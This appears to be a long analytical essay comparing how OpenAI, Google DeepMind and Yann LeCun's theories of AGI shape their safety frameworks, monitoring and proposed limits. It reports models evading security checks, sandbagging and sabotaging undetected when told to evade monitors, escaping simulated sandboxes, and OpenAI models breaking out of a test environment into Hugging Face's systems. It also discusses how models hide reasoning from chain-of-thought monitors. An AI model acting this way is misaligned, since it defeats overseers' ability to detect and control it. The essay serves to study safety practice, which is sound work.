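Pachocki calls this the company's "primary bet". By his account, OpenAI saw the method's potential while developing reasoning models, and the design of o1-preview supports his recollection. The bet is good evidence that theories can shape safety work, because a lab that expected general AI to come from world models would have had no such text to read or protect.

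The bet has also worked in practice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and sometimes got around its restrictions. In one case the model deliberately evaded a security check, and its reasoning showed that it was doing so.

### Why the reasoning is becoming harder to read

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had trouble controlling what their reasoning contained, which makes it harder for them to hide anything. Six months later, the company released GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controls its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform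 on purpose without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside innocent-looking text.

OpenAI also judges Astra to be better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. A model that is harder to monitor might also receive fewer flags, which weakens this evidence, but OpenAI has other alignment tests that favour Astra.

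The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar trend across several developers' models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. The researchers tested how hard a maths problem models could solve without writing out any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only six-minute problems. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

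AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (sealed-off computer environments) while a monitor checked only their actions. One of the models was a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off. In the weakest sandbox, it escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all its runs, so if that refusal rate also applied to the weakest sandbox, about one run in six there ended in an unnoticed escape (0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 0.16). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. These results matter for OpenAI because a lab that can no longer trust its models' written reasoning has to rely more on monitoring their actions.

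OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki co-wrote, uses two rough indicators to study what makes models harder to monitor: how well a model reasons without writing and how well it controls what it writes. Models that are better at predicting text after pretraining also reason better without writing, and some changes to network design improve this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

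Scaling therefore undermines the safeguard that OpenAI built around it. Bigger and better pretraining lets a model work through steps without writing them down, as it once had to, and more reinforcement learning can make it better at controlling what it writes. Pachocki says the safeguard is also weakening because agents now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, and it is becoming hard to do so without also shaping the reasoning around them.

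Pachocki doesn't think the problem is hopeless. He wants OpenAI to learn which training objectives damage the reasoning and to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that read a network's internal activity. He also expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress, and believes no lab can responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He argues for continuing at all because the world will need powerful, aligned AI to defend itself against other AI. The argument is serious because someone else may well build the dangerous systems, but the defensive systems would come from the same training methods and be just as hard to monitor.

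### The Preparedness Framework

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) puts much less weight on misaligned agents than Pachocki's essay does. It covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI sets thresholds and prepares safeguards for three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

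OpenAI can put dangers that don't yet meet those tests into a research category, where it promises to study them and develop ways to measure them. This category includes nuclear and radiological weapons and most of the dangers from misaligned agents, such as acting alone over long periods, hiding abilities during tests, copying themselves and resisting shutdown, and undermining safeguards. OpenAI says it doesn't track autonomous action and self-copying because it doesn't yet understand in enough detail how they would cause severe harm. That is a reasonable scientific standard, but OpenAI expects autonomous agents and has no thresholds for some of the main things that could go wrong with them.

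Each tracked category has a High and a Critical level. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. A model reaches High in self-improvement when it helps OpenAI's researchers, relative to their work in 2024, as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. At that level, the framework specifically requires only security controls, mainly against theft. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, welcomed the new attention to misaligned models inside the company but pointed out that only the cyber category triggered safeguards against such models. Giving hundreds of AI engineers access to the lab's code seems an equally good reason to require those safeguards.

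A model reaches the Critical threshold for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if AI makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. OpenAI's example of that speed is producing a new generation of models, such as the step from o1 to o3, in four weeks. This implies a 2024 pace of 20 weeks per generation, or two to three generations a year. At four times that pace, OpenAI would produce about ten generations in a year without reaching the threshold for speed. Even at five times the pace, about three more generations would arrive in the three months or so needed to show that the speed-up was sustained.

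This is the main reason to think the Critical level comes too late. Anthropic sets its threshold at a doubling. OpenAI could answer that the superhuman scientist should appear first and trigger the rule. It could also point out that it requires extra safeguards for models it expects to reach the Critical level. Both answers depend on the judgement of its Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that assesses models, which OpenAI's leadership can overrule.

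Version 2 also dropped persuasion as a category. OpenAI argued that political manipulation by AI does not fit its definition of severe harm and needs solutions across society. It now handles the problem through usage rules and investigations of influence campaigns. The theory doesn't require this change, and Pachocki himself expects some future agents to bargain with people, trick them or blackmail them. The framework now covers manipulation by an agent only as part of the research category on long-range autonomy.

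As the theory would predict, the framework has no category for robots or for drift after release. It applies to new or updated releases with a plausible chance of crossing a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover. If a model's values changed gradually while its abilities stayed the same, OpenAI would have no obvious reason under those rules to test it again. OpenAI might still notice the change, because it now checks all of Astra's tool-using work for customers for signs of misalignment.

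### Hugging Face and the pauses of 2026

In July 2026, several unreleased OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pachocki writes that the OpenAI models followed a rule against manipulating people but went beyond their task in other ways that violated the spirit of their training. The break-in was one of several events in 2026 that led OpenAI to stop some of its work.

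| When | What prompted the pause | What OpenAI paused |
|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July | A long-running model got around restrictions during internal use | Staff access to that model |
| July | The Hugging Face break-in | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access |
| August | The break-in, and signs that Astra might be Critical for cyberattacks | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned training run of that kind; many Astra and cyber projects |
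| 20 September to 1 October | An agent in training reached the internet | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models |

Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It then confirmed that Astra had reached that level, and released the model on 3 September. OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough, and it limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities. The framework allows such a release, but OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, and the update wasn't ready.

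On 18 August, OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), promising that the new framework would cover training as well as release and would involve outside organisations. On 28 September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for written safety arguments before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said a framework to codify them was still in progress. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards at each stage from research to release, including sandboxes, alignment tests and close monitoring. No third version of the Preparedness Framework had appeared by early December. OpenAI's practice is therefore ahead of its published rules, and outsiders have less to hold it to.

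The new practices did not work as planned in the September incident. Under the August rules, staff who received a top-priority alert had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm or pause the work. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first got online, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

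### Why nobody was watching the training run

OpenAI had the right kind of monitor in July but wasn't using it on the model that escaped. Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. That is surprising from a lab that expects models to do research on their own soon.

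OpenAI says it had concentrated its monitoring on the areas it considered most dangerous, which were models that staff were using internally and frontier reinforcement learning runs, and had not covered every run with tools. But METR tested the monitoring system that OpenAI was using in July and found that it did not cover reinforcement learning runs when the test began.

The framework probably contributed as well. It requires safeguards against a High-level model's misbehaviour before release or large-scale internal use, and requires safeguards throughout development only at the Critical level. A model still in training or testing that OpenAI didn't consider Critical could fall outside both rules. The company had also treated written reasoning partly as a way to study how models generalise, which researchers can do with a sample of runs, whereas using it as an alarm requires monitoring every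 run.

The computing power needed for monitoring may have mattered too. The new monitors use roughly 20% as much as the model activity they check, and a lab that believes computing power drives progress will be reluctant to divert that much. But within weeks of the break-in, OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for all tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluations of models at least as capable as Sol, so it evidently could spare the computing power once it thought the monitors were necessary. OpenAI already knew from its theory what kind of system to worry about, but it only began to worry about its existing systems after an incident.

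### Who works on self-improvement risk

OpenAI's hiring fits the theory better than its framework does. In December 2025 Altman advertised on X for a head of preparedness, and the problems he listed included gaining confidence in the safety of systems that can improve themselves. The following February the company recruited Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run the preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks.

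Reports conflict on whether the team still exists. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July, as part of what the company called streamlining before a share offering. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) covers that report and OpenAI's denial. A spokesperson said the team still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improvement reporting to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* describes a single change of leadership.

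Neither side disputes that different people now lead on different risks, or that Scandinaro now works on the implications of recursive self-improvement. Splitting the work can put risk assessors closer to the engineers who build the systems, but it can also leave nobody considering all the risks together. That would matter for an agent whose cyber skills help it interfere with AI research. Assigning the former head of preparedness to self-improvement suggests that OpenAI takes this risk seriously, though it doesn't show how many people or how much computing power come with the job.

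### Limiting models by how well they predict text

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise over time, and a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) says the company wants the first check to be how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI would judge when a model has reached a limit by using perplexity, a measure Pachocki suggested, along with other tests.

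Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. These pieces are called tokens, and many of them are whole words. If a model gives the tokens that actually appear the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Suppose a text begins "She put the kettle" and continues "on for tea". A model gives "on" a probability of 1/2, "for" 1/4 and "tea" 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. This means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1. The pretraining loss in Kaplan's charts is the logarithm of perplexity.

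The proposal bases a safety rule on the theory that models become more intelligent as they get better at predicting text. Predicting the next line of a mathematical proof, for example, requires some grasp of the mathematics. If the theory is right, how well a model predicts text is a measure of its intelligence. This measure, perplexity, also avoids the weakness of rules based on computing power, because it falls whichever way a lab improves its pretraining.

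A limit on how low perplexity can go is more closely connected to Pachocki's safety bet. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without writing anything down, so the limit would also restrict reasoning that a chain-of-thought monitor can't see.

Kaplan, replying for Anthropic on 4 December, offered to collaborate but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. A reasoning model gains a great deal from the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, and a test done before that stage would not measure those gains. The objection is awkward for OpenAI because its own theory gives such training a central role.

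Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. Just splitting the same text into smaller tokens changes the score. If a model gives "on for tea" an overall probability of 1/64, its perplexity is 4 when it reads the phrase as three tokens (the cube root of 64) and 2 when it reads it as six (the sixth root), though it predicts the text equally well. Larger tokens would make a model look weaker than it is. Labs could prevent this by measuring uncertainty per character, but they would still have to agree on the test texts and make sure nobody had trained a model to do badly on them.

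Kaplan also objects that a limit on perplexity would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which could keep improving their models without reaching the limit. This is more worrying because OpenAI's study found that reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they write in their reasoning. Labs might then build models that do less hidden reasoning but are better at disguising the reasoning people can read. The proposed monitorability check would have to catch this, but OpenAI has not yet specified what a model must do to pass it.

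## Google DeepMind: scaling plus one or two missing ideas

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now Google's main AI lab, and ran it until August 2026. His definition of AGI covers every human cognitive ability, so a model that did most paid work but could never come up with a new scientific theory would not count as AGI.

Hassabis expects large models to be part of general AI. In an interview published by CMSWire, he said there was plenty of room to improve pretraining, the training that follows it and models that reason before they answer. He also saw about an even chance that one or two big ideas were still missing, possibly in continual learning, memory or more efficient context windows (the text a model can take in at once).

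At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis named three gaps in current systems, according to Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO*: continual learning, long-term planning and consistency. By consistency he means that a model that can win a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad shouldn't fail an easy logic problem because it is worded oddly. The lab also works on world models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini* page lists Genie, which generates worlds that users can explore, and SIMA, an agent that learns in virtual 3D worlds.

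Hassabis most often names continual learning as the missing idea. In January he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that nobody had solved it yet. His belief in scaling predicts the same safety priorities as at Anthropic and OpenAI, but his belief that continual learning is also needed predicts that DeepMind will prepare for models whose values drift after release and put little trust in a single test beforehand.

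### How his forecast has changed

Hassabis shortened his AGI forecast during 2026, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In April he thought AGI was very likely within five years and called computing power the biggest bottleneck. By June he was predicting three to five years, and in October two to three. He has not said that the missing pieces are in place, and 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) notes that DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome.

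Planning may be the gap closing fastest. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) introduced Google's October model as state of the art on long-horizon tasks, which take many steps to finish. If this progress continues, long-term planning may need only more scaling.

A shorter forecast is hard to reconcile with a missing idea, because nobody can predict when a discovery will happen. Hassabis could answer that he gives about even odds that no new idea is needed, and that better models may help researchers find one if one is, but either answer would bring his view closer to Amodei's.

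Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced a reorganisation on 5 August in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis became DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the lab, according to ANI's *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026). DeepMind published its main safety plan and the current version of its safety framework while Hassabis still ran the lab, so they are a fair test of his influence.

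### Whether AI can build its successors without people

Amodei and Hassabis discussed recursive self-improvement at Davos in January 2026, in a conversation published by the World Economic Forum. Amodei thought models could soon build their successors without human help. Hassabis could see this working in coding and mathematics, where a computer can often check an answer quickly, but he thought it was still unknown whether the whole process could run without a person. Experiments in the natural sciences take longer to check, and a system that depends on robots or new chips can improve only as fast as someone can build them. He also thought current models might be unable to come up with good scientific questions.

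The disagreement affects how much warning a lab can expect. If people have to supply the questions, their working hours limit the pace of research, and a lab has longer to notice problems. If they don't, progress could go from ordinary to runaway within a few generations of models.

DeepMind's own experience has so far been closer to what Hassabis expected. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI was automating parts of the work, but people were still involved. By contrast, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Google assessed itself, while METR assessed Anthropic from outside, and the two may not have measured the same thing. Google could also be slower for ordinary reasons. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan,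 2026) reports that model delays and prominent departures preceded the August reorganisation.

Hassabis doubts the self-improvement loop but doesn't dismiss it. In July, he wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the world will need strong safeguards to keep control of agents that improve themselves. He also named cyberattacks and biological and nuclear threats, but didn't mention continual learning or robots.

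### The assumptions behind the safety plan

DeepMind set out its plan for AGI safety in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), whose 30 authors include the lab's co-founder Shane Legg but not Hassabis. The plan is meant for a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It concentrates on misuse and misalignment, and leaves out mistakes, in which an AI causes harm without knowing it will, because ordinary safety engineering already handles these fairly well. An AI running a power grid might make such a mistake by overloading a line that it doesn't know needs repair.

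Five assumptions determine what goes into the plan. The first is that the current paradigm will continue, with progress still coming from learning and search, more computing power and data, and better algorithms. The paper cites estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold each year, and that better algorithms double the effect of a given amount of computing power every eight months. Doubling every eight months is about a 2.8-fold gain each year (2^(12/8)), so together the two trends multiply effective compute by about 11 a year (4 × 2.8), slightly more than the ninefold growth in Anthropic's example. Assuming the paradigm will continue lets DeepMind concentrate on safeguards that fit the way developers already train and run models.

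The second assumption is that AI won't stop improving when it reaches human ability. Based on their ratings, the best chess programs would already be expected to score about 98.8% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. People can't reliably judge the work of a system that is much better than they are, so the plan uses AI to help them. For example, one model might write a long program, and another might point the human reviewer to the three lines most likely to contain a bug. Under the plan, AI would eventually do most of the intellectual work of safety research.

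The third assumption is that timelines are uncertain and powerful AI is plausible by 2030. DeepMind therefore wants safeguards it could put in place at short notice. It leaves out research that is more basic and might take many years to produce results, even if the benefits could be larger.

The fourth assumption is that progress may accelerate once AI automates research. The paper uses a standard growth model from economics:

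(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ.

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, I is research effort and θ is a constant. The left side is the growth rate of A. A larger β means new ideas become harder to find more quickly as A grows, and a larger λ means extra effort raises the growth rate more. If AI does all the research, effort grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then accelerates if λ is larger than β. With λ = 0.9 and β = 0.6, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.3, or about 23%. With the same λ and β = 1.2, each doubling lowers it by about 19%.

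Hassabis doubts the step in which effort grows with A. If a fixed number of people must choose the experiments, they may limit effort, and progress can slow even when λ is larger than β. Shah and colleagues find the evidence mixed but think acceleration is plausible enough to plan for. They respond by giving AI more of the safety work, so that safety work can keep up with AI progress.

The fifth assumption is that change is roughly continuous. AI abilities may improve very quickly, but they shouldn't jump when computing power and research effort rise gradually. This lets DeepMind test its methods on today's models and learn from failures. The lab can also postpone work on dangers that would arise only with much more capable systems, since it expects to have warning before those systems arrive.

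### The danger that the plan postpones

Goal drift, in which a model's aims change as it learns during use, is one of the dangers the paper leaves for later. An agent told to protect a firm's customers might, after months of reasoning about the business, come to see them as sources of revenue and protect the revenue instead. The paper acknowledges that enough learning of this kind could undo the safety training a model received before release.

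Shah and colleagues give reasons for waiting. Models in early 2025 learned too little while in use for their aims to shift in this way. Tests of quick learning were still easy for people and hard for AI. The architecture of current models also limits how much step-by-step reasoning they can do, and Shah and colleagues suggest that overcoming this may take a significant change. They ask developers to keep monitoring how well models learn while in use, and expect many of their methods to extend to goal drift if the danger becomes real.

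A breakthrough in continual learning would make goal drift a real risk. Postponing work on that risk does little harm if scaling alone is enough to reach AGI. But if Hassabis is right that AGI needs a new way of learning, the first AGI could be capable of the continual learning that the plan sets aside. The paper's own definition of AGI also includes learning new skills, which is in some tension with the plan.

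The first assumption conflicts with Hassabis's view less than it seems to. The paper counts new algorithms as part of the current paradigm, so continual learning could arrive without breaking the assumption. Its examples of a real break are systems that barely use learning and computer copies of human brains. Shah and colleagues admit that such a break would make many of their plans inappropriate, but the plans could also become inappropriate without one.

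Continuity is a better defence. New methods usually work badly at first, so DeepMind might see a weak continual learner in the laboratory long before a strong one. But the paper claims continuity only when the inputs to research rise gradually, and a new idea isn't a gradual increase in an input. DeepMind could have little warning if the idea works well as soon as someone applies it to a very large model.

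The paper is good evidence that beliefs about the path to AGI shape safety work, because it explains what follows from each belief. Here the beliefs that shape the work are those of the safety researchers, who assume more continuity with current methods than the lab's leader does.

### The levels in Frontier Safety Framework 3.1

Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026, and it was still the newest version Google DeepMind listed at the end of July. The framework has critical capability levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm, and lower tracked levels for less extreme harm. Its security levels come from RAND, and Google defines level 2+ as RAND's second level with extra protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups.

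| Level | What would reach it | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, tracked | Help for people with low to medium resources that creates a material risk of significant harm | None specified |
| The same weapons, critical | Help for the same people that adds to expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks, critical | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add to expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
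| Harmful manipulation, critical but exploratory | An ability to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings, with severe harm a reasonable expectation | 2+ |
| Stealth and situational awareness, tracked | Enough awareness of its setting, and skill at evading basic oversight, that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control | None specified |
| Research acceleration, critical | AI use that has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | 3 |
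| Research automation, critical | An ability to do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

Most of this fits the scaling half of the theory. The new stealth level has a rule for deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Version 3.0 had no such rule for misalignment levels and treated them as illustrations. Once a model reaches the stealth level, Google periodically reassesses the risk, including the risk from agents inside the company, and may add safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitoring. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the tracked levels and the higher security standard but criticises the thin section on governance and the reliance on Google's own judgement.

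Google recommends stronger security for models that pose a greater danger of runaway progress. It recommends the highest level for full automation, because a thief with enough computers could use such a model to build much stronger ones. It recommends only level 3 for acceleration, partly because it expects the speed-up to come from combining models with company workflows, which would make stolen weights less useful by themselves. It thinks level 4 would work only if the whole industry adopted it.

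If Hassabis is right about missing ideas, models may reach the automation level late. A model could do all the engineering needed to scale up Gemini while people still led the search for a new learning method. On the most natural reading of "any team", that model wouldn't count, because it couldn't replace the people doing the search. It should reach the acceleration level sooner, but Google doesn't say how large an acceleration must be to count as substantial. That level also describes an acceleration that has already happened, whereas Anthropic counts one that it expects.

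The framework also requires safeguards against misaligned models only for outside release and high-risk internal use, not for further development. OpenAI had a similar gap when its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face. Google might strongly protect a model in training against theft without being required to monitor what the model does.

### What happens to the tests if a model keeps learning

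Google assesses a frontier model against the critical levels before first releasing it. After each later round of post-training, it compares the new version's abilities with those of the last version that went through a full assessment. It repeats the full assessment if the new version is materially more capable and the change could undermine the case that the risk is acceptable. Google also sets alert thresholds below the critical levels to leave a safety margin between assessments.

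AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public and gave it to a limited group. Suppose a different version of Argon had updated its weights every night from 1 October, using signs of whether people liked its answers. At release it could change the minds of 20% of volunteers in a manipulation test, and this figure rose by a quarter of a percentage point a day. If Google had set the alert threshold at 30% and the critical level at 35%, the model would reach the first on 10 November and the second on 30 November. The checkpoint procedure would not require Google to check the model on either date, because no round of post-training would have ended.

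Google could treat every nightly update as a new version. This could work because each version is compared with the last fully assessed model, so sixty small changes would add up to a visible one. Google would need automated tests light enough to run every night, and the framework already allows for lighter versions of its evaluations.

Nightly tests could still miss a change in values. Suppose the imaginary Argon refused 95% of dangerous requests in October and 80% in November, while its scores on general benchmarks stayed the same. As under OpenAI's rules, the drop in refusals alone would not require a full reassessment. Google also monitors its models after release and may update its safety case when it learns of incidents, so it might find the change that way, but somebody might already have used the model to do harm.

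The procedure would be harder to apply if the model adapted separately to each person, since there would be no single checkpoint to test. The Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users by August, according to ANI. If one personal copy in 10,000 became dangerous, about 95,000 people would have one. A random test of 1,000 copies would have about a 10% chance (1 − 0.9999^1000) of including a dangerous one. Google would have to test about 30,000 copies for a 95% chance.

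Despite these problems, the April framework may still have suited the models Google was releasing. Google reviews it at least once a year and expects it to change substantially, so it could rewrite the procedure before releasing any continual learner to the public. But if Hassabis's October forecast is right, there might be only two or three annual reviews left before AGI.

Hassabis's own policy proposal has the same weakness. In his July essay he suggests an American standards body that would examine frontier models for up to 30 days before release. It would update its tests perhaps every quarter, and labs would work with it to fix critical vulnerabilities found later. He doesn't say when a model that changes after approval would need another examination. Hassabis talks about continual learning more than the other leaders do, yet he has proposed a system built around testing before release,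 which is strong evidence against the prediction.

### Why Google tests for manipulation

The harmful manipulation level is the most distinctive part of Google's framework. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that Google added it in September 2025, along with the risk that a model might resist shutdown. OpenAI had made the opposite decision five months earlier, dropping persuasion from its own framework, even though both labs expect scaling to take them most of the way to general AI.

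Google takes manipulation seriously enough to test for it at length. The Argon report has about 15 pages on manipulation, compared with about 12 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and seven on cyberattacks. But its chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on those weapons and on cyberattacks and none on manipulation. Google may have judged that Argon was too far from the critical level to need safeguards against manipulation. It calls the research new and the level exploratory, and it thinks manipulation would cause harm slowly enough for society to respond.

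Continual learning could make a model more manipulative, as in the imaginary Argon, because a system that learns from approval can discover what each person wants to hear. That would give Hassabis a reason to worry about manipulation, but he doesn't list it among the threats in his essay. Google defines it as a misuse risk and doesn't connect it to learning after release. A company whose products reach so many people has good reason to worry about persuasion whatever its theory of AGI.

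### Robots, recent research and hiring

The framework omits robots, but Google includes robotics in its wider research on AI risks, and DeepMind has published research on robot safety. The omission therefore reflects the framework's focus on severe harm more than a lack of interest in robot safety.

Learning after release gets less direct attention. The closest work is on AI control, which aims to prevent harm even if a model is misaligned. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026), from Google DeepMind's alignment team, describes a roadmap for AI control, a joint study with the UK's AI Security Institute, and monitors built into agents that Google uses internally. A monitor that checks an agent's actions is useful whether or not the agent's weights have changed since release. It might still need regular retesting, because an agent that learns could start to misbehave in ways the monitor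 hasn't been tested on.

According to the same summary, the team used to prefer conceptual methods that might work on superintelligence and avoided Gemini's immediate needs. Its newer line of work, called Deep Alignment, is closer to the current models. This change fits Hassabis's forecasts, because improving existing models makes more sense when there is less time left before general AI. It fits his list of missing ideas less well, since a new kind of learner might need the conceptual work that the team used to do.

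DeepMind's hiring shows a similar preference. Rohin Shah, the plan's lead author, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in 2026 that putting safety features into Gemini is harder than thinking of them. Engineers must satisfy hundreds of constraints, and changing one part can have unpredictable effects on another. The safety teams therefore need a higher ratio of software engineers to machine-learning researchers than they once did, though they still value conceptual ability. DeepMind was also hiring fewer people for this work than Anthropic or OpenAI. Any company with a product as large as Gemini would need such engineers, so the hiring is only weak evidence that DeepMind's safety teams expect AGI to resemble today's models.

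## Yann LeCun's world models, at Meta and at AMI Labs

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025, when he left to found AMI Labs, which he chairs. He dislikes the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is quite specialised. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he calls the goal advanced machine intelligence, or AMI. By this he means systems that use their senses to learn how the world works, that remember, reason and plan, and that are controllable and safe.

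LeCun therefore includes safety in his definition of what he is trying to build, while Amodei and Hassabis leave it out of theirs. His theory predicts that a lab that follows it will work hardest on preventing badly stated objectives and prediction errors, and least on preventing the misuse of text models.

### Why LeCun thinks language models will fall short

LeCun thinks language models have done well because language is easy to predict. Text draws on a limited stock of words, so a model can give every possible next word a probability, but it can't do the same for every possible next second of a busy street. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he accepted in Seoul in October 2026 that predicting the next word works very well for code and mathematics, but said that most information in the real world is much harder to predict.

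Driving is LeCun's favourite evidence of how much experience machines need. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) noted that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours, and that any house cat can plan complex actions. No company has yet built a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could. Transformer reports that Waymo's system has covered more than 200 million miles, which supports his point. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he was still describing language models as a dead end in July 2026.

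Kahn reported that LeCun also told an audience at Davos he couldn't imagine building agents that can't predict the consequences of their actions. The best reply is that language-model agents now exist and do long, complicated jobs. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had to take many steps, each depending on the result of the one before. Either language models have learned to predict consequences well enough for this work, or the work doesn't require a separate world model. The Othello experiment suggests that language models can learn such predictions from text, at least for a small world with exact rules.

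LeCun can answer that software also has exact rules and usually reports errors at once, unlike a kitchen. This is a fair defence of his claim about robots, but it narrows his claim about general AI, because much of people's thinking work reaches them as text, numbers and pictures on a screen. According to Transformer's article, language models are increasingly likely to cross some threshold of general intelligence before another approach can overtake them, because labs are using them to build their successors.

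LeCun's concession about code also matters for safety, because a model that is bad at clearing tables can still be good at breaking into computers. Even if he is right about the physical world, his theory gives a lab little reason to neglect the risk of cyberattacks.

### How the system predicts

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun described the alternative he later named objective-driven AI. It begins with an encoder, a network that turns data from cameras and other sensors into a state. The state is a set of numbers describing whatever matters for the task. For a car at a junction, it might contain the positions and speeds of the other cars. It would leave out the fluttering of leaves on nearby trees, which nobody can predict and makes no difference to the driver.

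A second network, the predictor, serves as the world model. If s[t] is the state at time t and a[t] is the action, then

s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).

LeCun's method for training these networks is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. During training, the encoder turns an earlier and a later part of a video into states, and the predictor estimates the later state from the earlier one. The training software scores the predicted state, not individual pixels. A model that had to draw every pixel, as Google DeepMind's Genie does, would use much of its capacity on details such as leaves.

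JEPA would fail if the encoder gave every scene the same state, because every prediction would be perfect but useless. LeCun therefore wants a training method that produces states that are both predictable and informative about the scene. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which let a robot move unfamiliar objects, shows that the approach works for short physical tasks.

The system also needs a way to choose between the futures it predicts. A cost module scores each predicted state, with higher scores for worse states. A planner, which LeCun calls the actor, then searches for the actions whose predicted states have the lowest total score.

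### How a guardrail changes a plan

Suppose the planner looks T steps ahead. It chooses the actions a[0], a[1], …, a[T−1] that minimise

C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]).

The cost of each predicted state has two parts:

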